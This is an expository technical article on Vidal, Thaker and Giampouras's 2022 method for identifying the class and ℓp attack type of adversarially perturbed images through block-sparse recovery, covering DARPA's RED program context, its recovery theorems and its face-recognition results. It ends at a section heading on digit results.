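# René Vidal's work on reverse engineering adversarial attacks with block-sparse recovery

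## Before 2022: adversarial attacks, sparse recovery and the DARPA program

An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to a machine-learning model's input that makes the model give a wrong answer. The input is usually an image, the model is usually a neural network that classifies images, and the change can be too faint for a person to notice. Most research on these attacks has focused on defense, which means keeping the network's answer correct. Reverse engineering an attack means working backward from the altered image to find what the attacker added, how the attacker computed it, and what the original image looked like.

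René Vidal took up this problem at Johns Hopkins University with Darshan Thaker and Paris Giampouras. *Reverse Engineering ℓp attacks* (Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal, 2022), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), gave geometric conditions under which the altered image alone determines both the kind of attack and the class of the original. The paper built on sparse recovery, a part of signal processing to which Vidal had contributed a decade earlier. By then DARPA, the research agency of the U.S. Department of Defense, was funding work on how to tell one attack from another.

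### What an attacker adds to an image

The clean signal x is the original image before the attack, written as a vector with one number per pixel. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, and the network receives x′ = x + δ. To keep δ small, the attacker chooses a norm, which is a way of measuring the size of a vector, and a budget ε that the norm of δ may not exceed. The three standard norms are the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes over all pixels, the ℓ2 norm, which is the Euclidean length of δ, and the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest absolute change to any single pixel. From here on, "attack type" means the norm that the attacker limited.

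Within the budget, the attacker wants to make the network's loss L as large as possible. (The loss is the number that training drives down, so a high loss means a bad answer.) Finding the true maximum is costly. A common shortcut treats the loss near x as a straight line, L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ, where the gradient g lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises. The attacker then only has to maximize g·δ, and for each norm there is a formula for the answer, which Thaker and colleagues use as their basic description of an attack. Take an "image" of three pixels with gradient g = (3, −1, 0.5) and a budget of ε = 0.1:

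| Limited norm | One-step attack | Perturbation δ in the example |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | ε times the sign of the largest gradient entry, at that pixel only | (0.1, 0, 0) |
| ℓ2 | ε times g, divided by the Euclidean length of g | about (0.094, −0.031, 0.016) |
| ℓ∞ | ε times the sign of g, at every pixel | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) |

The differences arise because each norm measures the size of a perturbation differently. An ℓ1 limit caps the total change across all pixels, so the attacker puts all of it where the loss is most sensitive. An ℓ∞ limit caps the change to each pixel separately, so the attacker changes every pixel by the maximum amount. Under an ℓ2 limit, the attacker changes each pixel in proportion to the gradient. Since the norm alone can change the shape of the perturbation for the same network, image and gradient, there is reason to hope that the attack type leaves a trace.

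Two things make the trace harder to read than the example suggests. Whoever receives the image sees only the sum x′, in which the perturbation is a faint addition to a much larger signal. And serious attackers take more than one step. The standard iterative method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Villalba, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Learning to Classify and Detect Adversarial Attacks*, write as

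δ ← P(δ + α · sign(g)).

In each round, the attacker recomputes the gradient g at the current altered input, moves δ by a step of size α, and applies a projection P that brings δ back inside the budget if the step took it outside. Attackers typically repeat this from several random starting points and keep the perturbation with the highest loss. Because the gradient changes between rounds, the final δ has no simple formula like those in the table. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a single ℓ∞ step from δ = 0.

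### Recovering a signal from a few examples

Recovering a unique x and δ from x′ requires assumptions about what clean images and perturbations look like, because any guess at x fits if δ is set to x′ − x. One such assumption, used in sparse recovery, is that a signal is a weighted sum of only a few columns of a known matrix, called a dictionary.

John Wright and colleagues applied this to face recognition in 2009. Their dictionary consisted of the training photographs, one per column and grouped by person. Photographs of one face under changing light lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, so a new photograph of a person is roughly a weighted sum of that person's earlier ones. To recognize a face, the method looks for a sparse set of weights that rebuilds the new photograph and checks which person's columns those weights belong to. Finding the fewest nonzero weights is intractable in general,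 so the usual practice is to minimize the ℓ1 norm of the weights. This is a convex problem, which standard solvers can handle, and it tends to give sparse answers.

The same device can absorb damage to the image. Wright and Yi Ma showed this in 2010, and Thaker and colleagues take their result as the point of departure. Let D be the dictionary and c the weights, and solve

minimize ‖c‖₁ + ‖δ‖₁ subject to x′ = Dc + δ.

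If the true weights and the true corruption are both sparse enough, the solution is exactly the true pair, and Dc is the clean signal. For example, if a few pixels of a portrait are blacked out, assigning those pixels to δ adds little to the objective, whereas changing the weights until a sum of faces reproduces the black dots adds much more.

The ℓ1 norm does not depend on which columns belong to the same person. Ehsan Elhamifar and Vidal addressed this in *Block-Sparse Recovery via Convex Optimization* (2012). A vector of weights is block-sparse if its nonzero entries fall in only a few predefined blocks, however many there are inside each block. In place of the number of active blocks, they minimize the ℓ1/ℓ2 norm, which is the sum of the blocks' Euclidean lengths. Suppose the dictionary holds two photographs of each of two people. The weights (3, 4 | 0, 0) use only the first person, and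 the weights (3, 0 | 4, 0) mix the two. Both have two nonzero entries and an ℓ1 norm of 7, so ordinary sparse recovery does not favor either. Their ℓ1/ℓ2 norms are 5 and 7, so minimizing that norm favors the first, which uses only one person.

With corruption included, the 2012 problem is to minimize ‖c‖₁,₂ + ‖δ‖₁ subject to x′ = Dc + δ, where ‖·‖₁,₂ is the ℓ1/ℓ2 norm. On their conference slides, Thaker and colleagues present this as the direct predecessor of their method and identify its weak point, which is that δ is "assumed to be sparse." The 2012 recovery conditions were also demanding, because the subspaces spanned by the blocks had to be disjoint (any two meet only at the origin) and sufficiently far apart in angle.

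Adversarial perturbations violate the sparsity assumption. In the three-pixel example, only the ℓ1 perturbation is sparse, while the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations change every pixel. Emmanuel Candès, Justin Romberg and Terence Tao (2006) had developed theory for dense errors of limited Euclidean length, but it guarantees only stable recovery, meaning the answer is close to the truth but not exact. Because adversarial perturbations are tiny, an approximate answer may be of little use.

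The other gap matters more for reverse engineering. In the classical problem, δ stands for whatever the dictionary cannot explain. Removing it cleans the image but doesn't identify the type of attack, which is half of what Vidal's group wanted to know. An adversarial perturbation is far from arbitrary, since it depends on the norm, the loss, the network and the image. That dependence ought to help, but it is hard to express in a form that sparse recovery can use. Thaker and colleagues also point out that most of the theory concerns reconstruction, and that the classifiers derived from it are different from the neural network under attack. In response, they gave perturbations their own dictionary in 2022.

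### DARPA's Reverse Engineering of Deceptions program

Outside signal processing, the demand to identify attacks as well as remove them came from people who wanted to know who was behind them. DARPA's *Reverse Engineering of Deceptions (RED)*, a notice issued in July 2020, invited proposals for a program of the same name. It covers attacks on machine-learning systems as well as falsified images, video, audio and text aimed at people. DARPA wanted techniques that would automatically reverse engineer the "toolchains" behind such attacks, reasoning that knowing the tools and processes may help identify an adversary.

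The program had two phases, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics (2020). Researchers would first produce algorithms that identify toolchains, and then develop databases of toolchains large enough to support attribution and defense. The long-term goals were methods that need little prior knowledge of a specific toolchain, learn its signature from a few attacks, group attacks into families without supervision, transfer from one kind of deception to another, and scale to the volume of the internet. Proposals could run to eight pages and were due on 30 July.

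Route Fifty's *Reverse-engineering deception-based attacks* describes how, according to DARPA, an analyst could use the name of the tool behind an attack. If the attacker has slightly modified a publicly available toolchain, that is evidence that they have the skill to modify an existing tool. If the perturbation resembles nothing on record, the attacker may be highly skilled and well funded. Either finding could also suggest which defense to use. DARPA conceded that real cases would be messy, because a toolchain may contain several tools, including some used to hide the deception.

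Attribution in this sense is a different goal from defense, which DARPA was funding separately. In its solicitation for the *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)* program, DARPA asked for theory, algorithms and evaluation methods that would make machine-learning systems more robust to attack. A defense succeeds if the network gives the right answer, even if it discards all evidence of how the attack worked. Dotter, Xie and colleagues at the MITRE Corporation made a similar distinction in *Adversarial Attack Attribution* (2021). They assumed that someone had already flagged an input as adversarial and asked only how the attacker had made it. They hoped that the answer, alongside other evidence, would help tie an attack to a threat group, as hackers' habits and malware do in ordinary cybersecurity.

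It is hard to infer who carried out an attack from the method used. Dotter and colleagues themselves cite Clement Guitton and Elaine Korzak's (2013) argument that the sophistication of a cyberattack is not necessarily evidence of who carried it out, which counts against part of DARPA's reasoning. Code for the common attacks is also free to download, so learning that a perturbation obeyed an ℓ∞ limit narrows the field of suspects very little, though it may still help in choosing a defense.

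Vidal's connection to RED is through an award to the University of Maryland. In *Soheil Feizi Funded by DARPA to Develop Adversarial Counterattack Program*, Herd reported for the university that Feizi, a computer scientist there, was lead principal investigator on a two-year, $971,000 DARPA award. His three collaborators, Vidal, Najim Dehak and Jesús Villalba, were all at Johns Hopkins. Feizi said the aim was to "attack the attacks" instead of improving defenses. Herd describes RED as something the team would design, so it is unclear whether the money came from the DARPA program of that name.

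Villalba and colleagues, including Dehak, state that DARPA RED supported their work under contract HR00112090132. Moayeri and Feizi, from the other half of the team, list the same contract number in the acknowledgments of *Sample Efficient Detection and Classification of Adversarial Attacks via Self-Supervised Embeddings* (2021), but do not name RED.

The documents place Vidal on a RED award but do not show that RED funded the 2022 paper, *Reverse Engineering ℓp attacks*. The preprint names no funder, and the Zenodo record lists only European Commission grant 844290, for HyPPOCRATES, a project on medical hyperspectral images and video. The paper clearly overlaps with RED in subject and even in vocabulary. On the ICML slides, Thaker and colleagues describe the input as a signal corrupted by an attack "from toolchain" A, meaning a list of possible attacks. DARPA used "toolchain" much more broadly,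 for every tool and process that an adversary had used.

### Attack classifiers before 2022

In 2021, several groups generated many attacks, labeled each with the method that produced it, and trained a classifier on the result. Dotter and colleagues did this with three attack algorithms, FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs, their classifier identified the right algorithm 70% to 78% of the time when all three attacks used the ℓ2 norm, compared with 33% for guessing. When FGSM and DeepFool used the ℓ∞ norm instead, accuracy fell to between 50% and 58%. On MNIST's handwritten digits, the same change raised accuracy to 99% or more. The classifier was less reliable on finer details, and could not identify the setting that controls how far a DeepFool ℓ2 attack overshoots. These attacks therefore leave a detectable trace, but how easy it is to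 identify the attack depends heavily on the images. Some parameters of a gradient-based attack can also be identified from hand-designed statistics: counts of which pixel values occur together, and the residue of a Laplacian filter, which responds to abrupt local changes.

Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, measured how much the clean image makes it harder to identify the attack. They trained a network to sort CIFAR-10 images into six classes, five for attacks and one for clean images. From the images alone, it reached 57.5% accuracy and recognized only 12% of the clean ones. Given the true perturbation as well, it reached 94.2%. An analyst never has the true perturbation, so they built a system to estimate it, Reverse Engineering of Deceptions via Residual Learning (REDRL). One network reconstructs the clean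 image, the system subtracts the reconstruction from the input, and a second network classifies the residual together with the input. REDRL also reached 94.2% on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of more varied pictures, accuracy was 59.4% from the images alone, 85.5% with estimated residuals and 95.7% with true perturbations.

Of the work before 2022, this comes closest to what Vidal's group set out to do, since it returns both a cleaned image and a label for the attack. Reconstructing the images raised a standard network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD attack from 2.1% to 90.9%, but on Tiny ImageNet only from 0.3% to 37.8%.

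High accuracy in identifying the attack is weak evidence that the system has recovered the true perturbation δ. Souri and colleagues trained the reconstruction network partly on the attack classifier's success, so training rewarded clues in the residual whether or not they belonged to δ. For DeepFool attacks on Tiny ImageNet, the classifier was 75.3% accurate with the estimated perturbation, compared with 64.0% with the true one.

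DARPA wanted methods that could learn from a few attacks, and Moayeri and Feizi worked on this problem. Their system, SimCat, passes each image through SimCLR, an image encoder that other researchers had trained without labels, and trains only a linear classifier on the encoder's 2,048 output values. With five examples of each of eight attacks on ImageNet photographs, it identified the correct attack 27.1% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. With 100 examples of each, it reached 58.1%. It did better at distinguishing ℓ2 from ℓ∞ PGD attacks on photographs of house numbers, reaching 81.5% with 50 examples of each.

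Moayeri and Feizi also tried an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defense. It reduced the accuracy of the detection-only version of SimCat from 73.2% to 39.3%. Retraining on such attacks raised accuracy to 71.7%. The result matters for reverse engineering attacks in general, because attackers who want to stay anonymous have good reason to disguise the traces they leave.

Villalba and colleagues, the team's speech researchers, found that it can be hard to tell whether an attack uses the ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm. They trained a network to classify recordings as benign or as one of eight attacks on speaker recognition systems. Its overall accuracy was 90.2%, but it identified only 42.7% of the ℓ2 PGD attacks correctly and labeled 46.5% of them ℓ1. Part of the reason may be that their PGD formula takes the same signed step for every norm and uses the norm only in the projection. Their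 models also generalized poorly to attack algorithms absent from the training data, the situation DARPA cared about most.

The confusion between ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks also arose with images. Thaker and colleagues note that the method in Pratyush Maini and colleagues' *Perturbation Type Categorization for Multiple ℓp Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2021) separates ℓ∞ attacks on images from the other two types, but does not separate ℓ1 from ℓ2. No classifier yet distinguished all three types for images, and none of these classifiers had conditions guaranteeing recovery of the clean signal and the attack type.

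## The 2022 model and its recovery guarantees

Earlier sparse recovery treated the perturbation as whatever the dictionary of images could not explain. Thaker and colleagues build it from examples instead, just as they build the image. Their model of an attacked image is

x′ = D_s c_s + D_a c_a,

where D_s c_s is the clean signal, D_a c_a is the perturbation δ, and c_s and c_a are vectors of weights. (The subscripts stand for "signal" and "attack".)

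### Two dictionaries and one convex program

The signal dictionary D_s holds training images, one per column, with one block of columns for each class. The analyst builds the attack dictionary D_a by attacking the same images and storing the perturbations as columns, with one block for each pair of class and attack type. For ten digits and three attack types, D_s has 10 blocks and D_a has 30. All columns have Euclidean length one, so the size of the image and of the perturbation is reflected only in the weights. Computing the attacks requires gradients of the network's loss, so the analyst needs access to the network that the attacker targeted.

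Suppose the attacker used an ℓ2 attack on a picture of a 3. Under the model, two blocks are enough to rebuild x′: the clean 3s, and the ℓ2 attacks on 3s. To find such a solution, Thaker and colleagues minimize the ℓ1/ℓ2 norm of both weight vectors, as Elhamifar and Vidal had done for one:

minimize Σᵢ ‖c_s(i)‖₂ + Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖c_a(i, j)‖₂ subject to x′ = D_s c_s + D_a c_a.

Here c_s(i) contains the weights on clean images of class i, and c_a(i, j) contains the weights on attacks of type j against images of class i. If the program works as intended, only one block of each vector is nonzero. The nonzero block of c_s gives the class of the original image (signal classification), the nonzero block of c_a gives the attack type (attack classification), and D_s c_s is the image before the attack.

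The objective does not link the two dictionaries. It allows a solution that combines clean 3s with attacks on 8s, although no real attack would produce that pair. It also does not use the attacker's budget ε, so a perturbation may be as large as the image. Any agreement between the two answers must come from the geometry of the dictionaries.

The model relies on a strong assumption, that each clean image is a weighted sum of training images from its class. Faces under changing light come close to satisfying it, but handwritten digits do not, as Thaker and colleagues acknowledge. They reply that block-sparse weights can still describe a curved set of images by combining flat pieces, each of which is accurate locally. With one block per class, though, each class has only one flat piece. Combining several would require smaller blocks or sparse weights inside each block, and the ℓ1/ℓ2 norm does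 not encourage sparsity inside blocks. They also suggest applying the model to features extracted from an image instead of its pixels.

### Why attacks on training images might be enough

An attack on a new image is not in the dictionary. The model therefore needs a reason to think that it is a weighted sum of attacks on training images of the same class, and Thaker and colleagues find one in the structure of ReLU networks. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Once we know which units are on, the whole network reduces to matrix multiplication and addition. The space of images therefore splits into regions, one for each on/off pattern, and inside a region S the network is an affine map,

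f(x) = Pᵀx + q,

where P has one row per pixel and one column per class. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image is P times the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's outputs. All loss gradients in the region thus lie in the column space of the single matrix P. Thaker and colleagues infer that the gradient at a new image is a combination of the gradients at training images in its region, and that one training image of the right class in the region is enough.

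That conclusion holds exactly for two classes and cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for training classifiers. The gradient of this loss with respect to the outputs is the vector of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the true class's entry. If the true class is the first, the vector is (p₁ − 1, p₂) = p₂ · (−1, 1). Multiplying by P gives p₂ times the difference between P's two columns, so the gradients of any two images in the region with that label differ only in length. None of the three one-step attacks depends on the gradient's length, so the attack on the new image is identical to the one on the training image, whichever norm the attacker limited.

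With three classes, a single training image is no longer enough. For example, two images of the first class with predicted probabilities (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) have output gradients (−0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (−0.5, 0.1, 0.4), which are not multiples of each other. The entries of each gradient sum to zero, so with r classes there are up to r − 1 independent directions. The output gradients of the training images in a region must span all of these directions to guarantee that they cover the gradient at a new image there. For ten digits, this requires nine suitable images per region.

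Even when the new image's gradient is a weighted sum of training gradients, its attack is guaranteed to be a weighted sum of training attacks only for the ℓ2 norm, where the one-step attack is the gradient rescaled. An ℓ∞ attack uses the signs of the gradient, and taking signs is not linear. Suppose two training images have gradients g₁ = (2, −1) and g₂ = (−1, 2), and the new image has gradient g₁ + g₂ = (1, 1). The training attacks point along (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so their weighted sums all lie on one line, which does not contain the new attack's direction, (1, 1). An ℓ1 attack can fail in the same way because it keeps only the gradient entry that is largest in absolute value. With g₁ = (3, 2) and g₂ = (−3, 2), both training attacks change only the first pixel, while the new attack, computed from the sum (0, 4), changes only the second.

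PGD adds a further difficulty because it recomputes the gradient at each step, so if the altered image crosses into another region, later gradients lie in the column space of a different matrix. The argument also requires training images in the right region. Thaker and colleagues consider this reasonable and cite work by Guang-He Lee, David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola showing that ReLU networks can be trained to have large linear regions. A network without that training may have much smaller ones.

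The guarantees also assume that all training images in a region belong to one class. In the two-class case without this assumption, a region could contain an image of the second class whose gradient points in exactly the opposite direction. Because weights may be negative, the attack on that image reconstructs the perturbation with the same objective value as the attack from the correct class, so solving the program does not determine which class is correct.

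On their conference slides, Thaker and colleagues say they "theoretically demonstrate" that gradient-based attacks on test images are sparse combinations of attacks on training images, but their argument proves this only in a narrower set of cases. Attacks from other regions may still approximate the attack on a test image well, since a block holds many of them, but the ReLU argument doesn't explain why they would. For most real networks, the attack model is better treated as a hypothesis to test by experiment.

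### When the correct blocks win

The recovery theorems assume the model holds and give conditions under which the convex program picks the correct blocks. The atoms are the columns of the dictionaries. The correct atoms are the clean images of the true class and the attacks of the true type on that class. They span the subspace V. All other atoms are wrong atoms.

Thaker and colleagues begin with a condition on cost, Proposition 5.1. It assumes that the subspace of clean images of the true class and the subspace of the matching attacks meet only at the origin. The program then recovers the correct class and type for every attacked image in V if and only if, for every nonzero x′ in V,

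(lowest cost of x′ using correct atoms only) < (lowest cost of x′ using wrong atoms only),

where "cost" means the ℓ1/ℓ2 norm of the weights. If the wrong atoms cannot produce x′ at all, their cost counts as infinite. The proof is an exchange argument. Suppose the best solution gave some weight to wrong atoms. Their contribution to x′ would itself lie in V, because x′ and the contribution of the correct atoms both do. Correct atoms could then replace it at a lower cost, so the solution was not the best after all.

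Recovering the blocks also recovers the clean image if the two subspaces meet only at the origin, because a vector in their sum then splits between them in only one way. If the subspaces overlap, the split is not unique, but Thaker and colleagues remark that the class of the image is still recoverable because attacks depend on the class.

A three-dimensional example with one atom per block makes the comparison of costs concrete. Let the clean image of the true class be e₁ = (1, 0, 0) and the correct attack e₂ = (0, 1, 0). The wrong atoms are a clean image of another class and an attack of another type, tilted by an angle φ above and below the direction (1, 1, 0):

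w₊ = cos φ · (1, 1, 0)/√2 + sin φ · (0, 0, 1)

w₋ = cos φ · (1, 1, 0)/√2 − sin φ · (0, 0, 1)

The attacked image is x′ = (1, 1, 0). (A real perturbation would be far smaller than the image, but equal sizes keep the numbers simple.) The correct atoms give x′ = e₁ + e₂, with weights that sum to 2. Adding w₊ and w₋ cancels the third coordinate, so a weight of 1/(√2 cos φ) on each also gives x′, and these weights sum to √2/cos φ.

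At φ = 60°, the wrong representation has an objective value of 2.83, and the program returns the correct one. At φ = 30°, the wrong representation's value is only 1.63, and the program returns the wrong class and the wrong attack type. The correct and wrong representations have equal values at 45°. The wrong atoms can rebuild x′ exactly at either angle, so the program returns the correct answer at 60° only because the alternative has a higher objective value. The 2012 theory required every pair of block subspaces to be disjoint, and Thaker and colleagues drop that requirement.

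### From costs to angles

Proposition 5.1 is hard to use directly, because it compares two optimization problems for every x′ in V. Theorem 5.5 replaces the comparison with a condition on angles. For a unit vector v and a set of atoms divided into blocks B of m columns each, the angular distance is

θ(v, atoms) = arccos( max over blocks B of ‖Bᵀv‖₂ / √m ).

The entries of Bᵀv are the cosines of the angles between v and the atoms in B. Dividing the length of Bᵀv by √m gives the root mean square of these cosines, an average that ignores their signs. The angular distance is therefore small if v points in roughly the same or opposite direction as most atoms in some block. When m = 1, it is the ordinary angle between v and the nearest atom or its negative.

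The covering radius γ of the correct atoms is the largest angular distance from a direction in V to the nearest correct atom. In the example, V is a plane, and the diagonal between e₁ and e₂ is the direction farthest from both, so γ = 45°.

Theorem 5.5 states that the program recovers the correct class and attack type if

γ(correct atoms) < θ(V, wrong atoms),

where the right-hand side is the smallest angular distance from any direction in V to the wrong atoms. In the example, the direction in V nearest to w₊ and w₋ is again the diagonal, at angle φ. The condition reads 45° < φ, which is exactly where the costs cross.

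The proof bounds the two costs in Proposition 5.1 separately. To begin with, Thaker and colleagues divide both dictionaries by √m, which raises all costs by the same factor. The lowest cost using correct atoms is a convex minimization problem, and by strong duality it equals the value of a maximization problem:

maximize w · x′ subject to ‖Bᵀw‖₂ ≤ √m for both correct blocks B.

Since x′ lies in V, only the part of w inside V affects the objective. That part has length at most 1/cos γ, because every direction in V is within an angle γ of the correct atoms and a longer vector would violate one of the constraints. The objective value using correct atoms is therefore at most ‖x′‖₂/cos γ.

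For the wrong atoms, suppose some weights on them rebuild x′, and take the inner product of both sides with x′. The left side is ‖x′‖₂². The right side is at most ‖x′‖₂ · cos θ times the cost, because no wrong block lines up with x′ more closely than θ allows. The cost using wrong atoms is then at least ‖x′‖₂/cos θ. If γ < θ, then

cost with correct atoms ≤ ‖x′‖₂/cos γ < ‖x′‖₂/cos θ ≤ cost with wrong atoms,

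and Proposition 5.1 gives recovery. For the three-dimensional example, ‖x′‖₂ = √2, and the two bounds are 2 and √2/cos φ, which are the exact costs. In general the bounds are loose, so recovery can succeed where the theorem's condition fails.

Theorem 5.8 is less demanding, because it checks fewer directions. The vectors w in V that satisfy the constraints of the maximization problem form a convex set, the polar set of the correct atoms. A linear objective over such a set reaches its maximum at an extreme point, meaning a point that is not the middle of any segment inside the set. Thaker and colleagues call these extreme points the dual points. With A as the set of dual points, the condition becomes

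γ(correct atoms) < θ(A, wrong atoms).

For e₁ and e₂, the polar set is a square whose corners (±1, ±1, 0) are the dual points. With larger blocks, the polar set has curved sides and infinitely many dual points, though these points still fill a negligible share of V.

Theorem 5.8 can guarantee that attack types are told apart in cases where Theorem 5.5 cannot. For the three-pixel image with gradient (3, −1, 0.5), the ℓ2 attack points along the gradient and the ℓ∞ attack points along (1, −1, 1), only 36° away. Suppose the ℓ2 attack is the correct one, the ℓ∞ attack is the only wrong atom, and the clean image is perpendicular to both. The covering radius is 45°, which is larger than 36°, so Theorem 5.5 gives no guarantee. But the dual points lie halfway between the clean image and the ℓ2 attack (or their negatives), and the nearest is 55° from the ℓ∞ attack, so Theorem 5.8 guarantees recovery.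 Theorem 5.5 has the same problem with larger images. If the gradient's entries follow a normal distribution, the angle between the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks approaches 37° as the number of pixels grows, while two correct atoms never have a covering radius below 45°.

### Gaps in the guarantees

The definition of the wrong atoms in the preprint's theorems is incomplete. In equation 13, Thaker and colleagues list clean images of other classes and attacks of other types, but omit attacks of the right type on images of the wrong class. Their definition for Theorems 5.5 and 5.8 omits the same attacks, even though the convex program can use them.

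In the example with φ = 60°, adding the atom (1, 1, 0)/√2 as an attack of the right type on the wrong class makes recovery fail, although every condition as printed still holds. A weight of √2 on this atom alone reconstructs x′ with an objective value of 1.41 instead of 2, so the solution consists entirely of a perturbation, with no clean image. Counting the missing blocks among the wrong atoms corrects the statements and requires little change to the proofs. The corrected conditions are harder to satisfy, since an ℓ2 attack on a 3 must now also be distinguishable from ℓ2 attacks on 8s.

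Thaker and colleagues point out that the condition in Theorem 5.5 depends only on the dictionaries, so in principle an analyst could check it before seeing any attacked image. They do not compute either side of the condition for their faces or digits. A rough calculation suggests that raw images would usually fail it. If V has dimension d, the squared cosines between a direction in V and the 2m unit-length correct atoms add up to 2m/d on average over an orthonormal basis of V. For at least one direction, the sum is no larger than this average, which gives cos γ ≤ √(2/d). If d is 50, the covering radius is at least 78°.

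Theorem 5.5 would then require the root-mean-square cosine between a clean image of the true class and the images of any other class to stay below 0.2. Pixel values are nonnegative, so two images that are bright in the same places have a large cosine. Two faces lit from the front, or a handwritten 4 and a handwritten 9, will normally have a cosine above 0.2. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may still succeed on such images, but Theorem 5.5 is unlikely to explain why. The calculation does not settle whether Theorem 5.8 applies, because that depends on where the dual points lie.

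All three results also assume that x′ equals D_s c_s + D_a c_a exactly. A real photograph differs a little from every weighted sum of training photographs, and an adversarial perturbation is small by design. If that difference is about as large as the perturbation, the program may use attack atoms to fit ordinary variation between photographs. In practice, Thaker and colleagues solve a version of the program that tolerates some mismatch, and the theorems do not apply to that version.

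## How the 2022 method was computed and tested

The version of the program that Thaker and colleagues solve in practice is

minimize ½‖x′ − D_s c_s − D_a c_a‖₂² + λ_s Σᵢ ‖c_s(i)‖₂ + λ_a Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖c_a(i, j)‖₂.

The first term measures the mismatch between x′ and its reconstruction, and λ_s and λ_a set the penalty for using each dictionary. Every weight is zero if the penalties are too high, and if they are too low, the weights spread over many blocks and no longer identify one class or attack type. The dictionaries are large, so solving the full program for many penalty values would be slow.

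Thaker and colleagues handle both difficulties with an active set homotopy algorithm. The algorithm works with a short list of blocks (the "active set") instead of the whole dictionaries. It starts with penalties so high that all weights are zero, then lowers them in stages (the "homotopy").

### Adding blocks one round at a time

The algorithm chooses blocks by comparing them with the residual r = x′ − D_s c_s − D_a c_a, which is the part of the image that the current weights leave unexplained. The correlation of a block B with the residual is ‖Bᵀr‖₂, the length of the vector of inner products between r and the block's columns. At the optimum, every block with nonzero weights has a correlation equal to its dictionary's penalty, and no other block has a higher one. So if each penalty is at least as large as the highest correlation between x′ and any block of its dictionary, the all-zero solution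 is optimal. The algorithm starts there:

1. Set all weights to zero, so that the residual is x′, and start an empty list of blocks for each dictionary.
2. Find the highest correlation with the residual in each dictionary, and set λ_s and λ_a to a fixed fraction γ of these two values.
3. Add the block with the highest correlation in each dictionary to that dictionary's list.
4. Solve the program using only the listed blocks.
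5. If either list gained no new block in this round, stop. Otherwise, compute the new residual and go back to step 2.

In an example with one column per block and γ = ½, the clean images of two classes are (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), the two attacks are (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), and the attacked image is x′ = (1, 0, 0.2). The clean images have correlations of 1 and 0.6 with x′, and the attacks have correlations of 0.2 and 0. The penalties are therefore λ_s = 0.5 and λ_a = 0.1, and the algorithm lists the first image and the first attack. Solving the small program gives them weights of 0.5 and 0.1.

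In the second round, the residual is (0.5, 0, 0.1), and the same two blocks have the highest correlations. The penalties halve, the weights rise to 0.75 and 0.15, and the algorithm stops because it has found no new block. Separate penalties matter here because the attack's correlation was only 0.2, so a shared penalty of 0.5 would have given it no weight. The penalties also shrink the weights, so the recovered image is (0.75, 0, 0), a dimmer copy of the original.

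For ordinary ℓ1 problems, the weights change along straight lines as the penalty falls, so an algorithm can follow them exactly. With blocks, the weights follow a curved path, and Thaker and colleagues approximate it using a sequence of penalty values, an approach they call a heuristic. They solve each small program with a general-purpose convex solver, limited to 50 iterations. They do not prove that the final weights are optimal for the full program.

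### From weights to answers

The final weights may still involve several blocks, so the method needs a rule for choosing among them. To find the class, it keeps all the attack weights and tries the clean images of one class at a time:

predicted class î = the i that minimizes ‖x′ − D_s(i) c_s(i) − D_a c_a‖₂.

To find the attack type, it keeps all the signal weights and tries one type at a time, using only attacks on the predicted class:

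predicted type ĵ = the j that minimizes ‖x′ − D_s c_s − D_a(î, j) c_a(î, j)‖₂.

The second rule links the two dictionaries, which the convex program does not do. It also carries forward errors from the first rule. If the first rule classifies a 4 as a 9, the second selects the attack type from attacks on 9s. Because the second rule always selects one of the three attack types, it cannot identify an image as unattacked.

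Thaker and colleagues call the first rule the structured block-sparse classifier (SBSC) and the second the structured block-sparse attack detector (SBSAD). In a variant, SBSC+CNN, they rebuild the image from the predicted class's block and give it to the original neural network. Their baseline, BSC, is a block-sparse classifier like Elhamifar and Vidal's from 2012, with no attack dictionary.

### Results on faces

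The first test used Extended YaleB, a set of photographs of 38 people's faces under varying light. Researchers rarely use this dataset to study adversarial attacks, but it suits the model's assumption about clean images. The network under attack had three fully connected layers and classified 96.3% of unaltered faces correctly. Each dictionary block had at most 200 columns.

All the attacks were forms of PGD. For the ℓ1 norm, Thaker and colleagues used a method from Tramèr and Boneh's *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), which introduced it because ordinary PGD is inefficient under an ℓ1 limit. Each step changes every pixel whose gradient entry is above a chosen percentile, instead of just one pixel.

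| Attack on YaleB | Attacked network | BSC | SBSC | SBSC+CNN | Attack type (SBSAD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 15.1% | 79% | 97% | 93% | 52% |
| ℓ2 | 4.2% | 51% | 96% | 87% | 76% |
| ℓ1 | 53.7% | 81% | 96% | 93% | 39% |
| Average | 24.3% | 70.3% | 96.3% | 91% | 55.7% |

On attacked faces, SBSC was as accurate as the network had been on unaltered ones. Much of this accuracy comes from the block-sparse classifier itself, since BSC reached 70.3% without modeling the attack. The attack dictionary added another 26 points. It made a much larger difference when the original network classified the rebuilt images. The network averaged 91% on images rebuilt by SBSC but only 2.3% on those rebuilt by BSC, far worse than on the attacked images themselves. This is the paper's best evidence that the attack dictionary captures the perturbation.

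Identifying the attack type was harder. SBSAD averaged 55.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for random guessing among three types. For ℓ1 attacks, it found the right person 96% of the time but the right type only 39% of the time. So for most ℓ1 attacks, it did not achieve the joint recovery of class and type that the theorems describe.

It is unclear how strong the ℓ∞ attacks on faces were. The results list a strength of ε = 0.02, but the appendix gives 0.1, and Thaker and colleagues do not explain the difference.

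### Results on digits

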